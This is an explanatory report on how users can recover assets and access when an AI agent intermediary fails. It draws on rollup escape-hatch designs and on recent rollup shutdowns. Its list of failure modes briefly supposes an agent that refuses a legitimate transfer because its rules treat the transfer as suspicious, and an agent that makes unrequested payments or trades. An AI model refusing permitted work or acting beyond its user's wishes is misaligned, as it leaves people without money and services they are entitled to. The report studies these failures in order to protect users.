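# Guaranteed exit paths for users when an AI intermediary fails or refuses

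## What an exit path is, and why rollups are a useful comparison

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that breaks a goal into steps and uses outside tools to carry them out. By mid-2026 agents could act for their users "across much of their online lives", according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). Some of that work involves money, so a mistake or a failure to respond can be expensive.

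An agent that does this work is an intermediary between a person and something the person owns or has a right to. The term AI intermediary covers both the agent and the company that runs it, since the user depends on both. The operator is whoever runs the intermediary and can stop it, change it or shut a particular user out. The underlying service is the bank, blockchain, shop or agency that holds the asset or does the work. Sometimes the operator and the underlying service are one company, as when a bank offers its own agent. The user is then worse off, because the company that can switch off the agent can also freeze the account.

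An exit path is a way for the user to recover assets, data or access without the intermediary's cooperation. A cancel button in the agent's own app does not count, because it stops working when the app does, and neither does a promise from the support desk. A path is guaranteed if it exists before anything goes wrong and the operator cannot close it.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on agents that pay one another over blockchains, lists eight functions such a system needs. Two of them help explain how users come to depend on an agent. Identity links the agent to an operator, a service or a wallet (the account from which it spends), and authorisation fixes what the agent may do. Both are tied to the agent, so a user who has never set up her own link to the same account has no other way to reach it if the agent stops working.

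### A running example

Ruth is an invented tenant with one agent and three errands for it. On the first of each month it pays her rent from her bank account. It trades from her crypto account, within limits she has set. And since a pipe burst in her kitchen it has handled the insurance claim, sending receipts and photographs to the insurer and answering questions before the deadlines pass. She has three underlying services and one operator, which can fail her in several ways:

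- Outage: the agent stops responding on the last day of the month and the rent does not go out.
- Withdrawal by the provider: the company retires the product, and the agent never comes back.
- Wrong action: the agent pays the rent twice, or sells coins Ruth meant to keep.
- Refusal: the agent is running normally but declines a transfer because its rules treat the transfer as suspicious.
- Account suspension: the operator locks Ruth out while everyone else's agent goes on working.
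- Insolvency: the company goes bankrupt, and other people decide what happens to her files and to any money it was holding.
- A service that blocks agents: the insurer's website detects an automated visitor and turns it away, although Ruth authorised it.

An outage affects every customer at once, so the operator is under pressure to fix it. There is less pressure when a company suspends one person, who may have nobody to complain to except that company. When the AI takes a wrong action, the operator may be willing to help but unable to recover the lost money.

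If the insurer's site blocks Ruth's agent, she can still log in herself, but she can't send the agent in her place. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* traces such blocks to anti-bot rules from an earlier period, and argues for a "delegation principle" under which users are ordinarily entitled to reach services through agents they have authorised. Until services accept this proposal, an agent's access depends partly on companies with which its operator may have no agreement.

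### Four remedies that people run together

An "off switch" or a "way out" can mean stopping the agent, undoing its actions, recovering what the user owns, or getting the service another way. A user can have any one of these without the others.

Stopping an agent keeps it from doing anything more, but doesn't undo what it has already done or finish what it was about to do. If Ruth switches off her agent on the last evening of the month, before it has paid her rent, the rent will be late even though her money is safe.

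Undoing a finished transaction depends on someone else agreeing to reverse it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with other organisations, recommends that contracts name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value commitments. It adds that this recovery works "only at human speed", a serious limit when an agent can make many commitments in the time a person needs to contest one. It therefore also recommends getting the user's explicit approval before any irreversible step.

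Blockchain transactions usually have no cancellation period. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares them with ordinary requests to a web service such as a weather site. An agent can repeat a weather request, and an error does little harm. A signed blockchain transaction is final, an error can mean permanent loss, and anyone who holds the private key can authorise one. Users therefore need protection through approval before the transaction, because they can't rely on a refund afterwards.

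Recovery means getting back control of what one already owns, such as the balance, the coins or the claim file. Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, partly helps by giving people a right to take their data from one provider to another. But *Delegation Rights* (2026) separates moving data out of an account from acting inside one, and notes that a platform can honour the right to export while banning automated use of the account. Ruth, for example, could download her whole claim file and still have nobody to pursue the claim. Conversely, an agent may operate an account without exporting anything.

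That leaves completing the task another way, which is often the user's most urgent need. A user whose rent is due on the first still has to pay the landlord after recovering their balance.

| | Rent from the bank | Crypto trading | Insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Cancel its permission to pay | Revoke its permission to sign | Tell the insurer it no longer speaks for her |
| Undo an act | Ask the bank or landlord to return the money | Rarely possible once final | Correct the statement, if the insurer allows it |
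| Recover what is hers | Log in to the bank without the agent | Use a key that she holds herself | Obtain the letters, receipts and claim number |
| Get it done another way | Pay through the bank's app or a branch | Trade through other software | Telephone or write to the insurer |

Most of the entries for the bank and the insurer depend on those companies dealing with Ruth in person. For the crypto account, the equivalent has to be built into software in advance, which is why rollups are a useful comparison.

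### The parts of a rollup

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain, checking each other's work against common rules. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold assets and release them to anyone who meets its conditions. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain with smart contracts, is slow. Optimism's *Rollups Explained* (2026), a guide from a developer of rollup software, reports a historical rate of roughly 15 transactions a second and a recent average below 30.

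A rollup is a second blockchain that reduces the load on Ethereum by processing transactions itself and recording the data and results on Ethereum, which is called its base chain, or Layer 1. *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (Figueira, Derka and colleagues, 2025) describes the jobs involved. Suppose Ruth's crypto account is on a rollup and her agent sells some coins. The order goes to the sequencer, which puts incoming transactions in sequence and publishes them in batches on the base chain. The proposer runs each batch and posts the result there. Typically one actor does the sequencing, and often it does the proposing too.

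What the proposer posts is a state root, a short fingerprint of every balance and every other record on the rollup. The calculation uses a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a string of fixed length in such a way that changing the input changes the string. With four accounts whose individual fingerprints are $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$, a simple version of the root is

$$R = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big).$$

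If Ruth's account is the first, she can prove her balance to anyone who knows $R$ by supplying her record, $h_2$ and $H(h_3, h_4)$. The other person recomputes the root and checks that it matches $R$. This is called a Merkle proof, and it stays short as the rollup grows. In a binary tree like this one, proving one account's balance among a million accounts takes about 20 hashes. Ethereum's tree has a more complicated shape but works on the same principle.

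The last part is the bridge, a pair of contracts that connects the chains. When Ruth deposits ether, Ethereum's currency, the contract on the base chain locks it and the rollup creates the same amount on the rollup chain. To withdraw, she destroys the ether on the rollup, waits for the proposer to post a state root that covers the withdrawal, and submits a Merkle proof to the base-chain contract. The contract then releases the original deposit. How long this takes depends on how the base chain verifies the root. Optimistic rollups leave time for anyone to challenge it, commonly about seven days. ZK rollups attach a mathematical proof of correctness and need no challenge period, though producing and checking the proof takes time too.

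The *Glossary* of L2BEAT, a site that tracks and grades rollups, uses "operator" to cover the sequencer, the proposer, and anyone who can pause the system or upgrade its code. The term has a similar meaning for an AI intermediary, whose operator can also stop it, change it or exclude a user.

### Why the two users face the same question

Ruth's ether is in a contract on Ethereum. If the rollup's proofs work properly, the sequencer can't use its control over the order of transactions to forge her balance, but it can still delay her transactions or leave them out. If the operator disappears, no new state root reaches the base chain, so her withdrawal never appears there and the bridge can't release her ether. Figueira and colleagues describe the result as "trapping user funds". The deposit and the record that it is hers still exist, but the only ordinary way to withdraw it depended on the missing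 operator.

Her rent money is in much the same position when the agent fails. It is still in a bank account under her name, but to pay the landlord she needs her own login, a device the bank recognises and enough days before the rent is due. In both cases the user needs a route that avoids the operator, evidence that the system holding the assets will accept, and enough time to use them.

Rollup designers have had to build exit paths in code. They use an escape hatch, a mechanism that lets a user go directly to the base chain, either to make the rollup process a transaction (forced inclusion) or to withdraw assets by proving ownership (forced withdrawal). Because the contracts are public, outsiders can check who can block a withdrawal, how long the user must wait and who can change the rules. Terms of service for AI agents seldom specify these points as precisely.

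The availability of exit paths varies between rollups, so general descriptions can mislead. The Ethereum Foundation's *Layer 2 Ecosystem Overview*, a page for institutions from the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, presents direct withdrawal to the base chain as available to anyone. But Figueira and colleagues, who work for the rollup company Zircuit, found that many rollups had not implemented an escape hatch. Optimism, which has its own rollups to promote, is also more cautious than the Foundation, saying that users are protected only if the contracts in place let them bypass the sequencer or withdraw through Ethereum.

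Users can lose evidence as well as access. To build a Merkle proof, Ruth needs the data behind the state root. Many rollups publish this data on Ethereum in a cheap format called a blob. Under the original rules, Ethereum's computers had to keep blobs for only about 18 days, after which users may depend on archives. Other systems keep the data on a separate network, and if that network withholds it, users may be unable to reconstruct their balances even though nobody has falsified them. The insurance claim has the same weakness. If the letters and receipts exist only in Ruth's account with the agent company, she loses both the agent's help and her paperwork when the company suspends her account.

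The comparison with rollups has limits. The main risk with a sequencer is that it won't process a user's transactions, but an AI agent with permission to spend can also misspend the user's money. A contract on a base chain also can't make an outside party, such as an insurer, respond to the user.

### The final say and the walkaway test

The Ethereum Foundation has explicitly endorsed the idea that users should be able to get past whoever runs a system. On 13 March 2026 it published its Mandate (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), part constitution and part manifesto. The first principle gives users the final say over their "identities, assets, actions, and agents", and the document also affirms their right to leave any system that proves unfavourable to that control. The board's announcement, *The Promise of Ethereum* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), explains that the Mandate was written partly because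 more of life now runs through systems that people "cannot meaningfully leave". The same passage mentions the spread of AI-mediated environments.

The Mandate sets Ethereum a goal it calls the walkaway test. Ethereum passes if its protocol and core applications would keep working and developing even if the Foundation and today's main developers disappeared. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had already applied the phrase to applications in a New Year's Day post that Fortune (2026) reported. In a post on 12 January, which ForkLog covered, he compared the applications he wanted to a hammer, which is yours once you have bought it.

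A hosted AI agent could hardly pass in that form, because it runs on servers that somebody has to pay for. The arrangement around it can pass, depending on whether Ruth could still pay her rent, reach her coins and get an answer from her insurer if the agent company's whole staff vanished tonight. The result might well be different for each of the three. The Foundation also applies the test to users, who should not have to go through frequent, complicated migrations that create risks of their own. An agent service that made Ruth reconnect her bank, her wallet and her insurer every few months would do badly here even if she never lost any money.

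A second idea in the Mandate, the "zero option", fits agents better. Wherever an intermediary offers a way to do something, the Foundation also wants a direct way to be built, if one is possible, and to remain credible and accessible. It argues that the direct path lets people leave an intermediary that is already exploiting them, and that its existence restrains other intermediaries. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* (2025) reports an earlier version of the idea, "no indispensable intermediaries". The Ethereum Foundation's *The EF’s new structure* (June 2026) extends it to agents, saying that as more activity moves to them, users should grant them limited authority and be able to revoke it at will.

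These are the aims of one organisation, which is strongly committed to decentralisation and has no power to impose them. The Mandate acknowledges this, and also that most use of Ethereum still passes through partly centralised wallets, exchanges and data providers. Someone like Ruth can't fully have the zero option, because her bank is itself an intermediary. At most, she can have a way to pay the rent that avoids the agent but still relies on the bank.

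### No published scheme grades agents this way

L2BEAT has graded rollups since June 2023. Its *The Stages Framework* (2025) calls the grades stages, and a rollup reaches a higher stage as its users need to trust the operators less. No published scheme appears to apply these stages to AI agents acting as intermediaries. The comparison with rollups is an analysis, not an established standard.

People have extended the grading idea beyond rollups. DeFiScan presents itself as the L2BEAT of protocol decentralisation and assigns stages to financial applications on blockchains. A forum post, *Making Ethereum alignment legible*, proposes an "L2Beat for wallets". The closest example is *ERC-TBA*, a draft standard that grades Ethereum applications running partly inside secure hardware from Stage 0 to Stage 3. It lists "trustless agents" among its intended uses, but its scale is meant to measure how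 mature a deployment is. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) scores combinations of agents and blockchains on five dimensions, including how little trust they require.

Scales for AI agents mostly focus on how independently the agent acts rather than on whether users can exit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five levels and treats autonomy as a choice by developers, separate from the agent's capability. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act with considerable independence within set policies, and bases each promotion on demonstrated reliability, alignment and operational safety. An agent could earn every promotion and still be Ruth's only way of reaching her insurer.

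## How a rollup lets users leave without its operator

Ruth's ordinary withdrawal from a rollup can fail if the sequencer is offline or censoring her, or if the proposer posts no results. Forced inclusion deals with the sequencer's failure and forced withdrawal with the proposer's. A rollup can have either mechanism without the other.

### Forced inclusion

Suppose the sequencer ignores Ruth's withdrawal. On a rollup with full forced inclusion, which L2BEAT labels "self sequence", the process runs as follows:

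1. Ruth signs the withdrawal as usual but sends it to the rollup's contract on Ethereum, and pays Ethereum's fee.
2. The contract checks the transaction and adds it to a public log.
3. Every computer running the rollup's software reads that log. After a set delay, the rollup's rules make her transaction part of the chain, whether or not the sequencer picked it up.
4. The next correct state root to reach that point in the chain will cover her withdrawal.

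The delay is at most 12 hours on OP Mainnet and at most a day on Arbitrum One, two large general-purpose rollups, according to L2BEAT (*OP Mainnet*; *Arbitrum One*). The rollup keeps running during this time, and other users may not notice anything.

A weaker version puts Ruth's transaction in a queue on Ethereum. The sequencer can't skip her, but it can stop processing the queue. This doesn't guarantee an exit, but it discourages the operator from singling her out, because excluding one user means shutting out everyone and facing the complaints that an outage brings. A queue may not provide even that protection. On one project in L2BEAT's records, the operator can install a filter that censors withdrawals, with no notice period. *SoK*, a survey of sequencers by Motepalli, Freitas and Livshits (2023), listed zkSync Era as a rollup that let users request an exit through Ethereum but could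 refuse the request.

*Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) sets out what a forced queue should guarantee. New transactions join at the back, the order never changes, and whenever the rollup finalises a new state it must process at least the transaction at the front. If Ruth's transaction is in position $k$, the rollup must process it within $k$ new states. According to zkSecurity's *Beyond L2s Maturity*, the firm wrote the paper with Matter Labs, and they tested the model with Alloy, a tool that searches every combination of states up to a chosen size for one that breaks the rules. If the rollup finalises no new states, Ruth's transaction can stay in the queue indefinitely without breaking the guarantee.

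In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) collected 32 public incidents between June 2022 and August 2025, 19 of which were sequencer halts, outages or performance failures. They warn against assuming that a listed mechanism will work, because in many of these incidents the forced route was impractical for ordinary users, or its final step still depended on another component that the operator ran. They recommend judging forced inclusion by whether it is ready to use, with documented settings, public services that submit transactions for users, and tested fallbacks.

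### Letting someone else become proposer

Even if Ruth forces her withdrawal into the chain, she can't get her ether out of the bridge unless somebody posts a state root that covers the withdrawal.

Some rollups let anyone propose roots once the proposer has been inactive for a set period. Figueira and colleagues call this an "idle proposer" escape hatch and put the usual period at five to seven days, though one project in L2BEAT's data makes people wait 12 days and 17 hours. Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet have dropped the waiting period, so anyone can propose a root at any time by putting up a stake, which they lose if the root proves false. The stake is 0.08 ether on OP Mainnet and 3,600 ether on Arbitrum One. Ruth might be able to afford the stake on OP Mainnet herself, but on Arbitrum One she would depend on a much richer participant or on a group pooling its money, which the contracts allow.

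This approach has the advantage of keeping the rollup running, so Ruth and people whose assets are inside complicated applications can withdraw in the ordinary way. But whoever takes over needs the full records behind the last state root, which can't be recovered from the root alone. *Ideal Properties of Rollup Escape Hatches* (Gorzny, Lin and Derka, 2022) points out that rebuilding those records can take a long time, and that a ZK rollup may also require proving hardware that few people own. Several volunteers may do the same demanding work when the rollup needs only one result.

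The takeover rule also protects users only when the proposer stops posting roots, not when it is active and malicious. Suppose anyone may take over after seven days without a new root, and the proposer is working with the sequencer. The sequencer leaves Ruth's withdrawal out of every batch, so no root covers it. The proposer posts a valid root every six days, which resets the clock and prevents anyone else from taking over. Working forced inclusion would defeat this particular scheme, since no correct root could then omit her transaction.

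Opening the job to newcomers also lets them mount delay attacks, in which they file false claims or pointless challenges to hold up confirmation. Figueira and colleagues therefore ask whether a protocol is ready for open participation when the rule takes effect, at which point the usual operator will be missing.

Any such takeover also needs a working proof system, because Ethereum has to check whether a root submitted by a stranger is correct. In *Real State of L2s*, a talk for L2BEAT, Kiepuszewski argues that neither a takeover nor an escape hatch is possible without a proof system. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reports that L2BEAT has since changed its definition to count a network as a rollup only if it has a proof system that lets users withdraw when all the operators have vanished, although at Stage 1 users may still need help from a security council.

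### Paying users out from the last proven record

Figueira and colleagues propose a design that instead leaves the rollup stopped and pays users from its last proven record. They wrote it for the OP Stack, the software behind OP Mainnet and many other rollups, but explain it using a ZK rollup because the timing is simpler.

If the bridge contract hasn't received a new state root for longer than a time limit, $T$, anyone may escape. The contract checks this itself, so no one has to declare an emergency and the operator can't dispute it.

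The escape then relies on the last state root that came with a valid proof. Ethereum often holds newer data, because the sequencer publishes transactions before anyone proves the results. The design ignores that data, since a dishonest sequencer could have included a transaction that creates coins for itself. As a result, users lose any transactions made after the last proven root. IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on privacy for institutions, estimates that the gap between roots runs from minutes to hours. If Ruth's agent sold two ether to another user during that gap, Ruth gets the ether back and the buyer recovers the payment.

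Next Ruth has to prove her balance against that root $R$ with a Merkle proof. Say the four accounts in the earlier example hold 3, 5, 1 and 7 ether, and the first is hers. She submits her record, which contains her address and balance, along with $h_2$ and $H(h_3, h_4)$. If she writes 30 ether instead of 3, the fingerprint of her record changes, and the root computed from it no longer matches $R$. She can't fix this by changing the other two fingerprints, because finding values that produce $R$ would mean breaking the hash function. She can't use her neighbour's record either, because she has to own the address in it. Any computer that has rebuilt the rollup's records from published data can give her the other fingerprints, so she doesn't need the operator for this step.

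### Assets held inside other contracts

An ether balance is easy to prove because it is part of the account's own record. Most other tokens are contracts that keep their own tables of who holds what, so Ruth needs two Merkle proofs. The first shows that the token contract's record is under $R$. That record contains a second root, which covers the contract's storage, and the second proof shows that her balance is under that root.

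The bridge also has to identify which storage entry holds her balance. Otherwise a thief could point to any large number in the storage and claim it. Two widely used versions of the standard token code store balances in different places, so no single rule can locate them all. Figueira and colleagues add a small program on Ethereum, called a resolver, that gives the bridge the right location. They suggest default resolvers for the most common layouts, which would spare most token developers any extra work.

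A resolver can also make calculations. Uniswap v2 is an exchange in which users deposit two tokens into a shared pool and receive pool tokens as a receipt. Nobody owns any particular coin in the pool. If Ruth has $\ell$ of the $L$ pool tokens, and the pool contains amounts $X$ and $Y$ of the two assets, the resolver reads those figures from the proven record and awards her

$$x = \frac{\ell}{L}X, \qquad y = \frac{\ell}{L}Y.$$

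With 20 of 1,000 pool tokens, and 50 ether and 150,000 digital dollars in the pool, she gets 1 ether and 3,000 dollars.

A resolver determines who gets what, so a malicious one could take everything in the contract it covers. It is safest for the application to register its resolver while the rollup is still working, so that users can inspect it before they deposit. But developers have little reason to spend time on a feature they expect never to use. The design therefore also lets whoever originally deployed the application register a resolver after the operator has failed, but users of a late resolver must wait $2T$ instead of $T$. The extra time gives people a chance to inspect the code, though it doesn't make bad code safe. According to IPTF, most such applications currently have no resolver, which leaves their users' balances "effectively unescapable".

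Users whose wallets are themselves contracts face a further problem. These "smart wallets" are increasingly popular because they offer account recovery and limited keys for particular tasks, which people also need when they give an agent some authority. A smart wallet may have a different address on Ethereum, or none at all, so the bridge has no way to verify that the rollup wallet belongs to Ruth. Figueira and colleagues let whoever deployed the wallet register a second address that may withdraw its assets. If Ruth's agent company set up the wallet for her, her exit could depend on whether the company registered that address before it failed.

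### Why one escape ends the rollup

When the bridge pays Ruth, it stores a nullifier, a permanent record that she has claimed this asset. Without it, she could submit the same valid proof repeatedly, because the last proven root never changes. To keep nullifiers simple, the design doesn't allow partial escapes, so Ruth can only withdraw all of her ether at once.

The nullifier protects the bridge on Ethereum, but the rollup's own ledger still shows Ruth's old balance. In the four-account example, the bridge and the ledger both started at 16 ether. After Ruth escapes with 3, the bridge has 13 and the ledger still shows 16. If the operator restarted the rollup at that point, Ruth could spend her 3 ether a second time, and the bridge would run out before the last users could withdraw.

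Restarting safely therefore requires a hard fork, a change to the chain's rules or records that works only if everyone running the chain moves to the new version. Deducting 3 ether from Ruth's account would be simple. But if users have escaped from a trading pool, the pool's internal totals are also wrong, as are those of any program that relied on it. Figueira and colleagues think a restart would probably be undesirable.

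One user's escape can thus end the rollup in its existing form for everybody, which is a strong reason to make $T$ longer than any ordinary outage. According to L2BEAT, Lighter, a crypto exchange that runs as a ZK rollup, was down for four and a half hours in October 2025. If Lighter had used this design with a $T$ of four hours, any user could have made that outage permanent.

The effect of $T$ also depends on the delay before changes to the rollup's contracts take effect. If $T$ is longer than that delay, the operator can replace the contracts before users can leave under the old ones. If $T$ is shorter, users may start leaving before the operator can install a repair. Figueira and colleagues describe both dangers but match each to the opposite case, apparently by mistake.

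### A trigger for one user

The limit $T$, like the takeover clock, does not cover censorship of a single user. If new roots keep arriving while the sequencer censors only Ruth, the escape hatch stays closed and she has to rely on forced inclusion.

Lighter's escape hatch instead opens when the operator leaves a request unanswered. Ruth submits a forced request through Ethereum, and if the operator hasn't processed it within 14 days, anyone can freeze the contract. Users then withdraw by proving what they were owed under the last committed state root, as L2BEAT's *Exchange risk and how Lighter escapes it* describes. Ignoring one customer's request allows a freeze even if the operator serves everyone else promptly. This protects a user whose account the operator has suspended much better than a timer that measures how long the operator has been inactive overall.

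Lighter's contract had a deadline, a freeze and a payout function, but for a time its users still couldn't have left without the company's help. To use the hatch, they have to generate a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without setting out all the data behind it, using the exact program that the contract on Ethereum requires. L2BEAT noted on 5 January 2026 that the program's source code wasn't public. As late as April, according to Live Bitcoin News' *L2BEAT Just Removed a Major Trust Risk From This Ethereum L2*, nobody outside the company could have generated a valid proof independently, and the data on Ethereum wasn't enough to reconstruct everyone's balances. L2BEAT has since verified the code and published steps for repeating the check.

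### How many rollups offer an exit

Figueira and colleagues surveyed the rollups on L2BEAT's site as of December 2024:

| If the sequencer fails | Share | If the proposer fails | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can sequence their own transactions | 72.91% | Only approved proposers can act | 68.75% |
| Users can force a withdrawal through Ethereum | 10.42% | Anyone can take over after a delay | 20.83% |
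| Users can join a queue on Ethereum | 4.17% | Users have an escape hatch | 10.42% |
| No mechanism | 12.5% | | |

Of the rollups sampled, 87.5% had some protection against a failed sequencer, but only 31.25% let users withdraw without an approved proposer. These shares are consistent with a sample of 48 rollups. So at least 56% had the first protection but not the second. L2BEAT's data include such a project, where users can force transactions into the chain but withdrawals freeze if the approved proposers fail.

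Ishmaev and colleagues took a later and broader snapshot from L2BEAT, covering 129 projects in July 2025. A failed proposer could freeze withdrawals in 50.4% of them, and 13.2% had no forced inclusion. The two samples differ too much to show whether protections had improved, but in both, protection against a failed proposer was less common than forced inclusion.

L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* currently grades a rollup's handling of each failure green, yellow or red. For a failed sequencer, a rollup earns green if users can self-sequence, yellow if they rely on a queue that the operator can halt, and red if they have no route. For a failed proposer, a rollup can earn green by letting anyone post state roots when the operator fails to. An escape hatch can also earn green, but only on a rollup built for a single application. Since August 2025, a hatch on a general-purpose rollup has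 earned yellow because its scope is limited there.

By that standard, the design of Figueira and colleagues would presumably get a yellow rating on its intended OP Stack rollups. That seems fair, because a general-purpose rollup contains thousands of programs written by outside developers, whereas the developers of an exchange like Lighter know every kind of balance it holds and can write one exit program for all of them. If few outside developers register resolvers, users can't withdraw most of the assets held in those programs. OP Mainnet and Arbitrum One now avoid this problem by letting a new proposer keep the chain running.

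### How long an exit takes

| System | Type | Before the exit can proceed | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | Optimistic | Up to 12 hours to force a withdrawal in | A dispute clock of 3 days 12 hours for each side, with extensions |
| Arbitrum One | Optimistic | Up to 1 day to force a withdrawal in | 6 days 8 hours, or up to 12 days 17 hours if someone disputes the root |
| Lighter | ZK | 14 days after an unanswered request | Time to generate and submit a proof |
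| Figueira and colleagues' design | Either | $T$ without a new root, or $2T$ for late resolvers | Time to submit a Merkle proof |

On Arbitrum One, forcing the chain to include a withdrawal and waiting for an undisputed root takes up to 7 days and 8 hours, plus the time it takes someone to post the root. If a dispute lasts as long as the rules allow, the total approaches two weeks. OP Mainnet limits the harm from a dispute by keeping unconfirmed roots independent of each other, so a user whose root is under challenge can use a later one.

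A rollup's advertised withdrawal time is a poor guide to how long its users would wait if the operator disappeared. ZK rollups are usually quicker in normal use, but they can be slower in an emergency because the contract has to wait long enough to confirm that the operator has really failed. IPTF gives a range of hours to days for that wait, and Lighter's is two weeks.

People can also lengthen these delays. On OP Mainnet, the Optimism Foundation can pause withdrawals. A pause lasts three months unless the security council ends it early or extends it.

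### When everyone leaves at once

A hatch that works for Ruth alone may fail when every user needs it in the same week. Gorzny and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each use 20 applications, which makes 20,000 separate exits in total. At Ethereum's rate of about 15 transactions a second, those exits would fill the whole network for 22 minutes (the paper gives 37 because of a division error). Exits for a million people would take more than 15 days, even if nobody else used Ethereum. Fees would rise sharply, and IPTF notes that anyone without ether on Ethereum itself couldn't pay them.

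Users may be unable to withdraw some assets when many people are leaving at once. Motepalli and colleagues observed that withdrawing from the dYdX exchange in 2023 required another trader to take the opposite side of the user's position. Such traders may be hard to find during a mass exit.

These difficulties explain much of the wish list that Gorzny and colleagues drew up. An ideal escape hatch would be:

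- modular, so that developers can replace it with a better one;
- secure, after review and testing;
- correcting, so that users don't land somewhere from which they need another escape;
- able to release every kind of asset and record, not only simple balances;
- built in, with little or no work for each application's developer;
- efficient, needing few transactions on the base chain;
- global, moving the rollup's entire state together;
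- automatic once certain conditions hold.

They doubted that one mechanism could have all of these. Moving the entire state at once would spare users thousands of separate exits, but people would first have to agree on where to move it and which version to use, and that agreement can't be automatic. Of the 17 entries in their August 2022 table, two had no escape hatch, and only an early version of Fuel, which let anyone propose new blocks, met the global standard.

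Gorzny and Derka also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which measures its design against the same list. The paper claims that the design is modular, secure, correcting and automatic. It concedes that the hatch is neither fully built in nor global, because many applications need their own resolvers, and each user still has to send transactions. The paper calls the result a compromise.

### The parts that any exit needs

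These designs have five basic parts, and an exit for users of an AI intermediary needs the same five.

- A trigger the operator does not control. A missed deadline can open a rollup's hatch without anyone's permission, though IPTF warns that an operator who can change the contract instantly can also remove the hatch. Ruth's insurer would need to deal with her as soon as she asks, without waiting for the agent company to confirm that its product is down.
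- A record outside the operator's hands. Ethereum holds the state root and, on a well-built rollup, the data behind it. The insurer has its own file on Ruth's claim, but any photographs that her agent hadn't yet forwarded may exist only on the agent company's servers.
- Proof of the claim that the user can produce alone. Lighter's users lacked this while the exit program was secret. Ruth would lack it if her bank recognised only a login that the agent had created and stored.
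- A bounded delay. Two weeks may be tolerable for savings. It is no use for rent due tomorrow, so the limit has to come from the task and not from what is convenient for the operator.
- Protection against double claims. If the agent goes down on the last day of the month, Ruth may pay the rent herself, and the agent may then come back and pay it again. A nullifier prevents the equivalent on a rollup. Her bank could do the same job by cancelling the agent's outstanding instruction when she pays, or by refusing a second payment for the same month's rent.

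## What happened when rollups shut down

Three rollups closed permanently between September 2025 and July 2026, and a fourth is due to close on 15 December 2026. In all three closures, the operator set up a new way to recover leftover balances, so users did not have to depend on forced inclusion or forced withdrawal. However, their exits still depended on the operator's willingness to help.

### ZKsync Lite

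ZKsync Lite, which Matter Labs launched in 2020 and many people regard as Ethereum's first ZK rollup, stopped producing blocks on 4 May 2026. It handled payments, token swaps and digital collectibles but ran no outside programs, so it was about as easy to close as a rollup can be.

The rollup already had an escape hatch much like Lighter's, but it required a zero-knowledge proof that is hard to generate. L2BEAT's *ZKsync Lite* warns that users who can't generate the proof could lose funds. Matter Labs made withdrawal easier with an upgrade, logged by L2BEAT on 12 May, that froze the rollup and moved tokens to a new claim contract on Ethereum. Users withdraw from that contract with an ordinary Merkle proof.

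They can do this without the company's website. Matter Labs' *ZKSync*, the project's code repository, provides the final balances for download and a program that builds the proof. Anyone willing to run a computer for about six hours can also rebuild the rollup's original root from the data to check whether the published balances match the ones the rollup last proved.

ZKsync's governance system can still upgrade the claim contract and will decide what happens to unclaimed balances, according to its forum, ZK Nation (2026). Matter Labs kept the power to pause claims until the end of a security review. The old rollup contract also lost some of its protection in July, when its owner changed from a group that needed five of its eight key-holders to agree to a single Matter Labs wallet. Little money was left in that contract by then.

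Nobody appears to have published the total that remains unclaimed, though the claim contract is public and anyone could add up its balances. 36Crypto's *ZKsync Lite Deprecation Locked for May 4 Funds Still Claimable* reported that the bridge held about $50 million in December 2025 and $33.9 million in late February, when the team confirmed the closing date. About $24.9 million of the February total was in stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar), according to ChainCatcher's *ZKsync Lite will cease operations on May 4th*. L2BEAT's late June count of $20,300 covers the old contract after most of the money had moved to the new one, so it doesn't show how much users had withdrawn.

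### Polygon zkEVM

Polygon zkEVM was a general-purpose rollup on which outside developers had built lending pools and exchanges. It held $187 million at its peak in March 2024, according to CryptoPotato's *Polygon’s zkEVM Never Adopted Blobs, Now Running at a $1M+ Annual Loss*. In June 2025 its developer, Polygon Labs, announced that the sequencer would run for another 12 months. Polygon (2025) promised to keep forced transactions "permanently enabled" so that users could leave at any time. It expected these transactions to be difficult, however, and told less experienced users to leave before the sequencer stopped.

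The promise did not last. By late October 2026, L2BEAT's *Polygon zkEVM* listed forced transactions as disabled, although the code for them still existed. L2BEAT doesn't date that change, but it reports that an upgrade on 3 December 2025, about halfway through the notice period, removed the system that proved the rollup's results to Ethereum. After that, Ethereum checked only the bridge's accounts, to stop the rollup taking out more than it was owed. A single approved signer vouched for everything else, including who owned what. Users who stayed for the full year therefore had much weaker protection in the second half.

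Polygon gave 1 July 2026 as the closing date in its final reminder, but 3 July on the page it published afterwards. The earlier date mattered for some users because Alchemy, a company that connects applications to blockchains, ended its support on 1 July, according to its *Polygon zkEVM Deprecation Notice*.

Users can now claim balances from ordinary wallets, meaning those controlled by one private key, on Ethereum. Singhal's support article *Recovering Funds from Polygon zkEVM* describes the steps. The user connects the old wallet to a claims site, which finds the balance owed. She then signs a transaction and sends it to Ethereum, and the assets arrive in the same wallet. She doesn't fill in a form or open a support ticket, and Polygon never holds the assets.

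However, Polygon runs the site and will retire it after 31 December 2027. The reminder described assets left after that date as "abandoned". The later page says that owners don't forfeit them to Polygon, but that other means of recovery "may not be practicable". Unless someone else provides a tool, this difference in wording may matter little to a user who misses the deadline.

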